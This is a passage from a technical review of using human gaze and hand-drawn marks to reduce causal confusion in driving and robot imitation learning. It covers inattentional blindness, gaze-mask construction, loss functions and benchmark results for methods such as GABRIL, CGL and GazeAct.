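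Huestegge and Böckler suggest that drivers skipped looking at the hazard to save time, because medium-level scenes took longer to judge and drivers had been told to respond quickly. A driver about to take over is under similar time pressure. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 42 new participants photographs for a quarter of a second, with the hazard at the centre of the screen or 5.5 or 7 degrees away from it. Participants pressed the key for 86.7 per cent of high-level hazards, 58.2 per cent of medium-level hazards and 11.9 per cent of scenes without a clear hazard. Distance from the centre did not significantly affect these rates, but participants responded about 50 milliseconds more slowly to medium-level hazards away from the centre.

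These were still photographs, and a side mirror is much more than 7 degrees from the road ahead, so the figures don't apply directly to cyclists seen in mirrors. Ryu, Cooke and colleagues (2020) report in *Watch out for the hazard!* that blurring peripheral vision made people better at perceiving hazards. Blur removes fine detail but leaves large shapes and movement, which may be all a driver needs to react.

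Experience can make the gaze record less informative. Vater and colleagues report that expert drivers look mainly at the road ahead, while novices look around more. Experts may make better use of peripheral vision, or they may be better at keeping their attention on the road ahead. The first explanation is uncertain because Huestegge and Böckler found that experienced and inexperienced drivers did not differ in how they picked up hazards from the periphery. Drivers also rely more on peripheral vision on familiar routes. A safety driver who covers the same test route every day may therefore rarely glance to the side, even when reacting to something there.

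The problem is smaller for people who review text. Away from the point of gaze, crowding makes letters hard to read when other letters surround them, so a reviewer whose eyes never came near a line probably didn't read it. An operator who watches a robot on a large monitor is more like the driver, because movement near the edge of the screen can attract the operator's attention without a fixation.

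### Looking without taking in

People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when the person is busy with another task and the thing they miss is unexpected but plainly visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

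A gorilla is irrelevant to a search for nodules, and experts may be especially good at ignoring irrelevant things. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint more often than novices did. They interpret this as a sign of expertise. But people also miss things that matter to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road.

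Crash investigators use the phrase "looked but failed to see" for drivers who pull out in front of a vehicle, often a motorcycle, that they should have been able to notice. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, recreated the situation in a simulator with 45 drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each driver came to a junction with vehicles approaching from both sides, at a distance where that driver was about 50 per cent likely to pull out. If the driver began to pull out, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which vehicles had been there. Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, although 11 of them had looked at it.

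Those 11 drivers had looked at the motorcycle they failed to report for about as long as at one they reported on another trial. But they had last looked at the unreported motorcycle 2.2 seconds before pulling out, compared with 1.0 second for the reported one, and had made more head movements in between. Robbins and colleagues suggest that some of these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it. Eleven drivers are too few to rule out a modest difference in looking time.

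An analyst may wrongly attribute a takeover to whatever the driver was looking at. Suppose the driver hears an ambulance and takes over while happening to look at a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. From the gaze record, the analyst could conclude that the pedestrian prompted the takeover. The length of the look may not reveal the error. The results from the junction suggest giving more weight to a look in the last second before the onset than to an earlier one, but in this example the misleading look is also the last one.

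### Causes that don't come through the eyes

Much of what an eye tracker misses is what the overseer hears. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, a driver responds to car horns, and can do so without looking at anything. An ambulance siren may prompt a driver to check the mirror, but one who knows what a siren means can start to pull over without checking it.

A recording of a siren does not show whether the driver heard it. *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions* reports an experiment in which people experienced a drive as driver or passenger, with either little or much to look at, and then answered questions about it. Asked about the sound of braking, 84.6 per cent answered correctly after the simple drive and 51.9 per cent after the busy one. Some of those who answered incorrectly may have heard the braking and forgotten it, but *Establishing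 gaze markers of perceptual load during multi-target visual search* describes several experiments in which people were less likely to detect a sound at all while doing a demanding visual task. A microphone outside the car may also pick up a siren before anyone inside a closed car could hear it.

Sound can also change how drivers use their eyes. Vater and colleagues cite an experiment in which loud music made drivers slower to report events in the periphery but helped them detect targets in the centre. A cabin microphone therefore provides useful context even when the sound it records didn't prompt the takeover.

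Drivers feel a car's movement through the inner ear and the seat. A grinding vibration, a sudden swerve or late, hard braking can prompt a takeover while the driver's eyes stay on the road. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, record these movements. The analyst should look for them only before the driver's first input, because the driver's own braking and steering also shake the car. If the log already contains these measurements but the learner receives only images, engineers can make the cue available to the learner by adding the measurements to its inputs.

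Other causes leave less trace. A passenger may say "watch out", or the driver may smell burning. Drivers also remember earlier trips. A driver whose car took a bend too fast last week may take over before the same bend today, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The road video and gaze record from today's trip don't contain the reason, but a search for earlier interventions by the same driver at the same place might reveal it.

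| What prompted the takeover | What the gaze record may show | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Something in peripheral vision | Eyes on the road ahead | Video of the sides, the rear and the mirrors |
| A siren, horn or engine noise | Nothing unusual, or a mirror check after the onset | Microphones inside and outside the car |
| A jolt, vibration or swerve | Nothing unusual | Inertial sensors |
| A passenger's remark or gesture | Nothing unusual, or a look at the passenger | Cabin microphone and camera |
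| A smell | Nothing unusual, or a look at the dashboard | A spoken reason |
| Knowledge from earlier trips | Nothing unusual, or an early look at the place | Records of earlier trips, and a spoken reason |

The extra sensors record possible causes of an intervention. When a siren, a pothole and a passenger's remark occur within the same three seconds, the recording doesn't show which one made the driver intervene, and the driver's own account may be the only way to find out.

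### What a missing glance is worth

The example of the 200 takeovers assumes that the driver looks to the side before 40 of the 50 takeovers with a hidden cue (80 per cent). A missing glance looks like good evidence that the cause was in the camera's view because this assumption leaves a hidden cue in only 10 of the 130 takeovers without a side glance (8 per cent).

Let p be the share of all takeovers that have a hidden cue, h the share of those in which the driver looks to the side, and b the share of the other takeovers in which the driver does. Then

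P(hidden | no side glance) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

With the example's values of p = 0.25, b = 0.2 and h = 0.8, this gives the 8 per cent above. If drivers look at hidden cues only as often as Huestegge and Böckler's participants looked at medium-level hazards, h is about 0.4. The probability that there was a hidden cue, given no side glance, is then 20 per cent, barely lower than the 25 per cent the analyst started with. If h is 0.2, the same as b, the missing glance is not evidence either way.

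The value of h also differs between kinds of cue. Suppose 30 of the 50 hidden cues were cyclists and 20 were ambulances, and the driver looked to the side for 28 of the cyclists and 12 of the ambulances, still 40 in total. When the driver doesn't look to the side, the probability of a cyclist falls from 15 per cent (30 of 200) to 1.5 per cent (2 of 130), but the probability of an ambulance falls only from 10 per cent (20 of 200) to 6 per cent (8 of 130). So the analyst can almost rule out a cyclist, but not an ambulance.

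The remaining errors therefore follow a pattern. If the engineers train on all 130 takeovers as if each had a visible cause, 8 of the 10 wrong examples will involve ambulances. If those 8 takeovers happened mostly near a hospital, the learner could associate takeovers with hospital signs. And if the engineers use side glances to decide which sensors to add, they will see a stronger case for a side camera than for a microphone.

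When an overseer takes over without a side glance, "cause unknown" is a safer label than "cause in view", unless other recordings support "cause in view". This holds until experiments with planted cues have measured h for each kind of cue.

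## Turning gaze and attention maps into a training signal

If the cause of a takeover is in the learner's camera image, the driver's gaze can help the learner find it. Training on gaze requires converting the list of gaze points into a map laid over the image, and choosing a rule for how that map affects what the network learns.

### From gaze points to a mask

GABRIL, the method that Banayeeanzade and colleagues developed to reduce causal confusion, builds a gaze mask in three steps. It replaces each gaze point with a Gaussian, a round bump that is highest at the point and fades with distance, because the tracker has some error and the eye takes in a small area at a time. It then adds up the bumps from neighbouring frames and rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, the mask for frame i is

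ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|)), with j running from −k to k

where (xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ) is the gaze point j frames later (earlier if j is negative) and N is a Gaussian with that centre and variance. Both α and β are below 1, so gaze from a more distant frame makes a fainter and wider bump. Its weight is α^|j| and its radius, strictly the standard deviation, is γβ^(−|j|). The idea is that people remember what they looked at a moment ago, but it may have moved or stopped mattering since.

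For Atari games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues set α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. Suppose the camera in the invented test car records two frames a second, and frame i is the last one before the driver brakes. The driver watches a pedestrian up to that frame, then looks at the reflection of the "manual control" lamp to check that the automation is off. With k = 2, the sum has five terms:

| Frame | Time from frame i | Gaze on | Weight | Radius |
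|---|---|---|---|---|
| i − 2 | −1.0 s | Pedestrian | 0.49 | 15.3 |
| i − 1 | −0.5 s | Pedestrian | 0.70 | 15.2 |
| i | 0 | Pedestrian | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| i + 1 | +0.5 s | Lamp | 0.70 | 15.2 |
| i + 2 | +1.0 s | Lamp | 0.49 | 15.3 |

The weights add up to 2.19 for the pedestrian and 1.19 for the lamp. If the pedestrian's bumps don't overlap the lamp's, the rescaled mask is 1 at the pedestrian and about 0.54 at the lamp.

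The mask therefore gives a spurious cue more than half the weight of the true one, although the driver looked at the lamp only after starting to brake. GABRIL includes later gaze on purpose, because people often look at things that are about to become important, and the whole recording is available by the time training starts. This is reasonable for training on ordinary demonstrations, but it makes the mask useless for dating the cause of a takeover, since a glance after the onset can't have prompted it. Even for training, a team working with takeovers would do better to leave out the terms from after the onset, which would reduce the lamp's value to 0 in the example.

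*Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) uses only past gaze. Its maps combine up to 30 gaze points from the previous 15 seconds, which is long enough to include many glances unrelated to the driver's next action.

They also remove saccades before building the map. GABRIL relies on the sum to do this, because the eyes cross a place too quickly during a saccade to build up much weight there, but the sum removes saccades only partly. If frame i falls in the middle of a jump between two long fixations, the mid-jump point has a weight of 1, and each fixation collects at most 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … = 2.33. The mask then has a value of more than 0.4 at a place where the driver saw almost nothing.

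The radius also matters, because a large one allows for tracker error but can't separate a pedestrian from a lamp that appears close by in the image. The Atari images are 84 pixels wide, so if γ is in pixels, the radius is 18 per cent of the image's width, and the mask's value is still 0.61 at that distance from the gaze point. In *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a radius of one degree on a screen 44.6 degrees wide, or about 2 per cent of the width.

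### Giving the network a mask as input

The most direct way to use a mask is to give it to the network along with the image. ViSaRL, a method that Banayeeanzade and colleagues compare with their own, adds the mask as an extra channel alongside the image's colour or brightness values.

AGIL has two pathways. One receives the ordinary image, and the other receives the image multiplied pixel by pixel by the mask, which darkens everything far from the gaze. The network averages the two outputs and predicts the person's action from the result. It keeps the ordinary image because people also act on things they remember but are no longer looking at.

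Gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) applies the mask inside the network. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. As Saran and Short describe it, GMD switches off units near the estimated gaze point less often than units far from it, in the first two layers that process the image.

These methods also need a mask after deployment, when there may be no overseer to track. AGIL therefore trains a separate network to predict gaze from the game's images and keeps running it while the policy plays. The prediction shows where people tend to look in such a scene, but not what a particular overseer is looking at now.

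### Using gaze only during training

Other methods leave the learner's inputs unchanged and add a term to the training loss. GRIL, a method applied to drone control, trains the network to predict the person's gaze coordinates as well as the action. To do both, the network has to learn features that help locate what the person looked at.

The coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) of Saran and Short penalises a network for ignoring places where the person looked. It works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a grid of activations that correspond to regions of the image. The method combines the activations into a single map f and normalises f so that its values add up to 1. If g is the gaze map, normalised in the same way, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

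CGL = Σ g · log(g / f)

where the sum runs over all positions in the map. A position with no gaze has g = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Saran and Short chose this form because people may need things they aren't looking at. The unattended parts don't escape entirely, though. Since f adds up to 1, any activation on the lamp leaves less for the pedestrian, and the penalty rises.

GABRIL compares the two maps by squared error instead. Its total loss is

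L = L(BC) + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

where L(BC) is the behaviour cloning loss, N is the number of images, M is the number of values in a mask and λ sets the strength of the gaze term. The encoder ψ turns an image into activations, and φ turns the activations into a map. To do that, φ takes their absolute values, averages them across channels, applies a softmax (which makes the values positive and their sum 1) and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

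A toy image with ten positions shows how the two penalties differ. The driver looks only at the pedestrian, so the gaze map is 1 there and 0 at the other nine positions. One network puts half its activation on the pedestrian and half on the lamp. Another puts half on the pedestrian and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. CGL penalizes both equally, at log 2, or 0.69. The squared error is 0.50 for the first network and 0.28 for the second, so GABRIL's loss penalizes a concentrated distraction such as the lamp more than activation spread across the image. It would penalize activation on a real cause just as much if the driver had noticed that cause in peripheral vision.

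Biswas and colleagues test what the network depends on by altering the image. For each image o, they make a copy o⁺ in which they blur the regions the driver didn't look at, and a copy o⁻ in which they blur the regions the driver did look at. If h is the network's internal representation, the loss is

max(‖h(o) − h(o⁺)‖ − ‖h(o) − h(o⁻)‖ + m, 0)

The loss is zero only when blurring the attended regions changes the representation by at least a margin m more than blurring the rest does. With m = 0.5, changes of 0.9 for the attended regions and 0.2 for the rest give no loss, and the reverse gives a loss of 1.2. Biswas and colleagues add a tenth of this loss to the ordinary driving loss and use the total to fine-tune a network that can already drive. The method doesn't require a convolutional layer. For a network that takes a list of objects as input, the same loss could work by masking objects.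 One weakness is that blurred images don't look like anything the car will meet on the road. Biswas and colleagues suggest that deleting unattended objects from the image would be a more direct test.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, divide each image into patches. They calculate an attention value for each patch, and the values add up to 1. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, turn gaze into the same form. They place a Gaussian at each gaze point, combine the points from a short period, and work out the share G of the total that falls in each patch. If S is the attention that the instruction gives to each patch, the training loss is

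L = L(action) + λ Σ G · log(G / S)

The second term has the same form as CGL, applied to attention instead of convolutional activations.

| Method | What gaze changes | Needs gaze, real or predicted, at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Adds a mask to the input image | Yes |
| AGIL | Adds a pathway that receives a masked image | Yes |
| GMD | Makes dropout less likely near the gaze point | Yes |
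| GRIL | Adds gaze prediction as a second task | No |
| CGL | Penalises low activation where the person looked | No |
| Biswas and colleagues | Makes the network more sensitive to attended regions than to the rest | No |
| GABRIL | Matches the activation map to the mask | No |
| GazeAct | Matches attention over patches to gaze | No |

Some of these methods train on generated gaze instead of gaze recorded at the time. For CGL, Saran and Short generated the maps with a network trained on real players' gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used the same kind of loss as GazeAct without an eye tracker, because a model trained on first-person video predicted the gaze. Biswas and colleagues also tried artificial gaze, which a program moved from object to object in a simulated street, favouring the car ahead. Such maps can direct a network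 towards the kinds of object that usually matter, but they can't show that a driver was watching the pedestrian and not the car ahead on a particular occasion.

### Moving gaze between cameras

A robot often has several cameras, and its operator may look at only one feed at a time. In GazeAct, operators switched between a fixed camera above the robot and one on each wrist, while the policy received all three images. Pani and colleagues therefore had to locate each gaze point in the two images the operator wasn't viewing.

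They first measured the cameras' positions and optical properties with a chessboard pattern. For each gaze point, they used depth data to find the corresponding point in space and projected it into the other images. Small errors in depth or in a wrist camera's position can shift the result, so a second program compares visual details around the projected point and corrects it. On 300 hand-marked frames, the average error was 2.57 patches with geometry alone and 1.36 with the correction. If the grid has 16 by 16 patches, 1.36 patches is 8.5 per cent of the image's width, which is enough to confuse two small objects side by side.

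The transfer fails when depth data is missing, when something blocks the view, or when the two cameras' views barely overlap. Over five tasks, 79.4 per cent of points transferred successfully to the left wrist image and 71.0 per cent to the right. For the others, Pani and colleagues substituted a map centred on the middle of the image, so the loss pulls attention towards the centre wherever the operator was looking. Switching the gaze loss off for that camera and frame would be more faithful to the recording. GazeAct keeps the original gaze and video, so other researchers could redo the transfer in this way.

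### Marking the image by hand

People can also say directly which parts of an image matter, by painting over them or drawing boxes around them. This takes more effort than wearing an eye tracker, so *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses software to do most of the drawing. In its method, EXPAND, a learner practises a task by trial and error. Every few episodes, a person watches a recent attempt, labels actions as good or bad, and picks out the objects that matter for the decision. An object detector finds the objects' outlines, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame, so the person doesn't have to mark every image.

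The learner estimates a value Q(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in situation s. If the person calls an action good but a different action has the highest value, the loss is the gap between the two values. If the person calls the highest-valued action bad, the loss pushes that action's value down until it is at least a set margin below the value of the next-best action.

The boxes then make each label go further. EXPAND makes several copies of the image, blurs everything outside the boxes by a different amount in each, and applies the same good or bad label to every copy. It also penalises any change in the values:

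L(I) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ ‖Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)‖

where fᵢ(s) is the i-th of n blurred copies and |A| is the number of possible actions. If blurring the lamp changes the value of braking, the learner was relying on the lamp, and this loss trains it not to. Anyone who implements EXPAND should check the direction of the mask. The formula for the blur, as printed, seems to blur the marked objects, whereas the text and the example image make clear that it should blur everything else.

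EXPAND doesn't need the boxes after training, just as the gaze methods that only change the loss don't need gaze. Unlike gaze, a mark is deliberate, so a stray glance can't produce one, and the person can mark something they noticed in peripheral vision. A box marks everything inside it as relevant and everything outside it as irrelevant, with no gradual fall-off. The person makes the marks when looking at an image again later, so the marks show what the person thinks in hindsight mattered, which may differ from what they reacted to. The person also can't select something, such as a patch of ice, if the detector has no category for it.

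For takeovers, the marking screen could include a "not in this picture" button. The driver could then report taking over because of a cyclist beside the rear door, without having to choose something irrelevant from the image.

### GABRIL's assumption and proposition

Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why gaze should help. They divide everything that affects the image into causal factors s, which a good decision needs, and confounding variables t, such as the brake light in the dashboard example. A policy is robust if changing t while holding s fixed leaves its actions the same:

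P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

The "do" means that somebody sets these values on purpose, instead of observing whatever values occur together. Assumption 1 makes the same claim about the gaze mask g:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

The proposition then states that the policy is robust if Assumption 1 holds and the network's features determine the gaze mask through an invertible function. For the proof, let the policy be π(o) = f(ψ(o)), where ψ produces the features and f chooses the action. If the gaze mask is g = φ(ψ(o)) and φ is invertible, then ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g), so the action is f(φ⁻¹(g)). The action therefore depends on the image only through the gaze mask, and since the mask doesn't change with t, neither does the action.

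The mathematics is sound, but invertibility is far too strong a condition for a useful policy, because it means the features contain nothing beyond what the gaze mask contains. Suppose a driver looks at a traffic light in the same way when it is red and when it is green. The two masks are identical, so the features must be too, and the car does the same thing in both cases. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They note that a policy that always takes the same action is also robust, and that a useful encoder has to keep more information than it needs to predict gaze, so φ won't be invertible in practice.

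GABRIL's actual φ is not invertible, because it averages absolute values across channels. Activations of 3 and −1 at one position give the same result as 2 and 2. The network can therefore match the gaze mask perfectly and still carry information about the lamp in details the average removes. Each activation in the last layer also depends on a fairly large area of the image, so one at the pedestrian may partly depend on a nearby lamp. The proposition explains the idea behind the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained with that loss will ignore the lamp.

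Assumption 1 can fail as well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that a confounder may distract even an expert. They reduced this risk during data collection by telling participants to look only at the monitor and discarding any episode in which a participant was distracted or performed poorly. A safety driver can't work under those rules. After a takeover, the driver has good reason to look at the "manual control" lamp, and does so because it has come on. The lamp's state is t, so the gaze now depends on t, and the mask directs the network towards the cue it should ignore.

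Before training on gaze, a team can check the assumption by switching the lamp on and off at random while the overseer watches otherwise identical scenes, then comparing the masks. If the masks differ, the learner will pick up something about the lamp from the gaze loss.

GABRIL also works only on locations in the image, and its developers say it is not designed to handle causal confusion over time, where a policy learns to repeat the previous action because people's actions change slowly. Biswas and colleagues point out that some causes, such as lighting, don't belong to any particular group of pixels, so neither a gaze point nor a box can pick them out.

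### Why a hidden cue stays hidden

All of these methods change how much weight the network gives to parts of the image it already receives. If a frame looks the same whether or not a cyclist is beside the rear door, the network can't tell the difference, however much gaze data it trained on. A predicted mask doesn't help, because it is calculated from the images. The methods that take a mask as input could in principle use live gaze instead, but only while an overseer is aboard.

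Glances outside the image can also do harm. Suppose the driver watches the left mirror for nine frames around a takeover, and the nearest gaze points inside the image come five frames before and five frames after the takeover, both on a parked van. Each has a weight of only 0.7⁵ = 0.17. But GABRIL rescales every mask so that its highest value is 1, so the van is marked as the full focus of the driver's attention. Moving the mirror glance to the left edge of the image, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos did in their corrected dataset, would instead direct the network to whatever is at that edge.

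Researchers can avoid this by discarding such frames. In AGIL, Zhang, Liu and their co-authors excluded the 5 per cent of frames without usable gaze, which occurred when the player blinked, looked away from the screen or the tracker lost their gaze. That is sensible when everything that matters is on the screen. For takeovers, the gaze loss should also skip these frames, but the team should keep the recordings, because a look away from the learner's image may be the only evidence of a cue that the image doesn't show.

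## Whether gaze reduces reliance on spurious cues

A learner that scores higher after training on gaze may still rely on spurious cues. The gaze may instead have helped it find small objects that matter, such as the ball in the game Breakout. To separate the two effects, researchers use each method to train one learner on ordinary recordings and another on recordings with a spurious cue added, then test the learners where following the cue causes mistakes. If gaze reduces reliance on the cue, adding the cue should lower the score less for learners trained with gaze than for those trained by behaviour cloning alone.

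### The previous-action test

The usual spurious cue is the person's previous action, printed on the image. De Haan and colleagues introduced this idea, and later gaze studies adopted it. In an Atari game, a symbol in the image shows the move the player made one step earlier. Players often hold the same move for many frames, so the symbol predicts the next move well.

Suppose a symbol shows the player's previous move, and the player repeats that move in 90 per cent of frames. A network that only copies the symbol will predict the player's move correctly 90 per cent of the time on held-out recordings. But when the network plays, the symbol shows the network's own last move, so the network will repeat its first move for ever.

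This test favors gaze methods. When Saran and colleagues tested CGL, they added the symbol to recordings from an existing public dataset, so the players could not have looked at it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also describe adding it to the training images. GABRIL's assumption that gaze doesn't depend on the spurious cue therefore holds by design. It is less likely to hold for a "manual control" lamp that lights up in front of a driver.

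### GABRIL's results on Atari games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran the test on 15 Atari games. For each game and method, they trained eight networks from different random seeds and evaluated each one 100 times. They measured a method's gain over cloning as

gain = (method's score − cloning's score) / cloning's score

and averaged it over the games.

In the game Qbert, adding the symbol cut cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597. With the symbol present, GABRIL scored 5,840, which was 2,243 points more than cloning and recovered about 44 per cent of the loss. Part of that gain is general improvement, because GABRIL also beat cloning by 660 points in the normal game. GABRIL's score still fell by 37 per cent when the symbol was added, so the network had not learnt to ignore it.

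The table compares the methods over all 15 games. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of its normal score that each method lost when the symbol was added, averaged over the games.

| Method | Uses gaze | Mean gain, normal games | Mean gain, symbol added | Average share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| GMD | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% | 25% |
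| GRIL | Yes | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% | 26% |
| CGL | Yes | 1.4% | 0.8% | 30% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Yes | 1.3% | 0.6% | 30% |
| ViSaRL | Yes | −11.8% | −1.4% | 22% |
| Behaviour cloning | No | 0% | 0% | 30% |

GABRIL's percentage lead over cloning doubled when the symbol was added. If gaze only made a learner better at the game, the lead should have stayed about the same. Adding the symbol also cost GABRIL a smaller share of its score than cloning in 13 of the 15 games, all but Phoenix and Up'n Down. Among the methods that add a term to the loss, GRIL had the next-largest gain, which was less than half of GABRIL's both with and without the symbol.

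OREO is a useful comparison because it doesn't use gaze. During training it hides whole objects at random, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. OREO matched GABRIL in the normal games, but adding the symbol cut its score by about the same proportion as cloning's and slightly reduced its lead over cloning. Adding GABRIL's gaze loss to OREO raised its gain with the symbol present from 11.3 to 29.3 per cent. This is good evidence that gaze contributed something that hiding objects did not.

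The share lost can also mislead on its own, because a method needs to score well as well as keep more of its score. A network that always made the same move would lose nothing. ViSaRL lost no more than GABRIL, but on average it scored below cloning in both versions.

According to the abstract, GABRIL's improvement over cloning on Atari is around 179 per cent more than that of other methods. This figure compares improvements, not scores. For example, a method that scores 20 per cent above cloning has improved 100 per cent more than one that scores 10 per cent above it, but its score is only 9 per cent higher.

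The 179 per cent also doesn't follow from GABRIL's row in the table. The closest match comes from GABRIL combined with GMD, which gained 22.7 per cent in the normal games and 32.7 per cent with the symbol. Those gains are 1.75 and 1.83 times the best gains among the earlier methods, an average of 1.79. If that is where the figure comes from, the combination's improvement was on average 79 per cent larger than the best earlier one, not 179 per cent.

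### Driving, and how much gaze is needed

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 200 demonstrations totalling 71 minutes. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 per cent on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. They report that this improvement was 76 per cent larger than the next best method's, a figure that again compares improvements rather than overall performance.

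The driving result is weaker evidence than the Atari result. It rests on one trained network per method, so some of the difference could be luck in training. The researchers picked ten driving tasks where they expected a lot of causal confusion, but they didn't plant a misleading cue in this experiment, so a better driving score could come from noticing pedestrians sooner or from ignoring something misleading.

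Gaze recordings are expensive, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained networks on two games, DemonAttack and Seaquest, using all the images and actions but applying the gaze loss to only a fraction of them. The networks still did reasonably well with 20 per cent of the gaze data. Among the normal versions of the games, GABRIL had its largest percentage gains in these two, so the result may not carry over to games where gaze helps less.

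This suggests that in a fleet of test cars, a few drivers with eye trackers might be enough to improve the learner's attention. Gaze is still needed just as much to explain individual takeovers, because if only one takeover in five has a gaze recording, the other four are no easier to explain.

### Why two studies disagree about CGL

In the comparison above, CGL was barely better than cloning when the symbol was added. Saran and colleagues, who developed CGL, reported that it beat cloning by 571 per cent in their own version of the test.

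Much of this gap may come from averaging percentages. In their experiment without the symbol, CGL's average gain over cloning with 15 minutes of data was 95 per cent. More than half of that comes from one game, Montezuma's Revenge, where cloning scored 100 and CGL scored 1,200, a gain of 1,100 per cent. Without that game, the average is 42 per cent.

The 571 per cent figure probably has a similar explanation. Saran and colleagues also report that the symbol reduced cloning's scores by 47.8 per cent on average and CGL's by 34.0 per cent. If cloning normally scored 100 in a game and CGL scored 195, those losses would reduce their scores to about 52 and 129, a lead of about 147 per cent for CGL. A mean of 571 per cent is hard to reach unless cloning scored close to zero in a few games.

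The two average losses are therefore the more useful result, and they still favour CGL. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, CGL and cloning both lost about 30 per cent. The experiments differed in several ways that could matter:

- **Games.** Saran and colleagues used 20 games and Banayeeanzade and colleagues 15, with only 11 in common. Montezuma's Revenge is not in the second set.
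- **Play.** In the dataset that Saran and colleagues used, the game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, which left time to look at everything important. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' players faced a moving game at 10 to 20 frames a second.
- **Quality of the demonstrations.** Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that cloning performed poorly on the older dataset, possibly because the players had not played well. A weak baseline leaves more room for gaze to help.
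- **Gaze maps.** Saran and colleagues used maps from a network trained to predict gaze, which are smoother than individual recordings.
- **Evaluation.** Saran and colleagues averaged 30 plays of each learned policy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues averaged 800, from eight separately trained networks.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which was responsible. The choice of settings may also have mattered. Saran and colleagues acknowledge that CGL needs extensive tuning to balance its two losses, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. In their study, with 15 minutes of data, CGL reached 95 per cent and AGIL 10. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, AGIL did better than CGL in both versions of the games.

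Saran and colleagues also checked whether AGIL's gains came from gaze or from its second pathway, which makes the network larger. When they fed that pathway the ordinary, unmasked image, the network beat cloning by 28 per cent with 300 minutes of data, compared with 52 per cent for AGIL. More than half of AGIL's gain could therefore have come from the larger network.

A second check used a form of cloning that has to infer the player's actions from the images. With 15 minutes of data, CGL's gaze maps improved its performance by 161 per cent on average, while maps that marked whatever was moving improved it by 134 per cent. Much of the benefit of gaze was therefore available from the video, though the gaze maps had a larger advantage over the motion maps with more data.

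### Robots that follow instructions

More recent studies train much larger models on gaze. For GazeAct, Pani and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model on 18 real tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a pill in a case. They ran the policies trained with and without gaze 100 times each per task. Average success was 48.1 per cent without gaze and 58.6 per cent with it. Success was higher with gaze on every task, by between 3 percentage points for hitting a nail with a hammer and 25 for placing a cup on a plate.

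Half of the runs included changes to the scene, such as distractors that were absent from training or new object positions. Success fell from 55.8 to 40.3 per cent without gaze and from 66.8 to 50.3 per cent with it. The drops, 15.5 and 16.5 points, are similar, so gaze improved the policy but did not make it noticeably less sensitive to the changes. The trials also don't test causal confusion, because a distractor that was absent from training could not have been associated with particular actions there.

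GazeAct provides stronger evidence that the gaze itself matters. On six tasks, Pani and colleagues replaced the recorded gaze with other maps and trained the policy again:

| Map used in training | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Weight near the centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Predicted by an off-the-shelf model | 67.2% |
| Recorded from the operators | 73.5% |

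The first two alternatives made the policy worse than using no map, so adding another term to the loss doesn't by itself explain the benefit. Predicted maps gave a little over half the improvement of recorded gaze. The remaining 6.3 points are the best available estimate of how much better it is to record gaze than to predict it, at least for these tasks.

Pani and Yang used predicted gaze throughout, and their results also depend on the quality of the gaze map. On simulated tasks in which the robot had to pick up an object from a particular place, success was 85.9 per cent without gaze and 95.5 per cent with maps from a model that predicts gaze from video. Success was only 86.3 per cent with maps from a model that predicts gaze from a single image, and 57.1 per cent with maps that gave equal weight everywhere. Fine-tuning the video model on the recorded gaze of people watching the simulation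 did not improve success, which was 94.8 per cent.

Two of the ten tasks in that set account for about 8 of the 9.6 points of improvement, and the policy trained with gaze did worse on two others. Averaged over this and three other sets of simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent.

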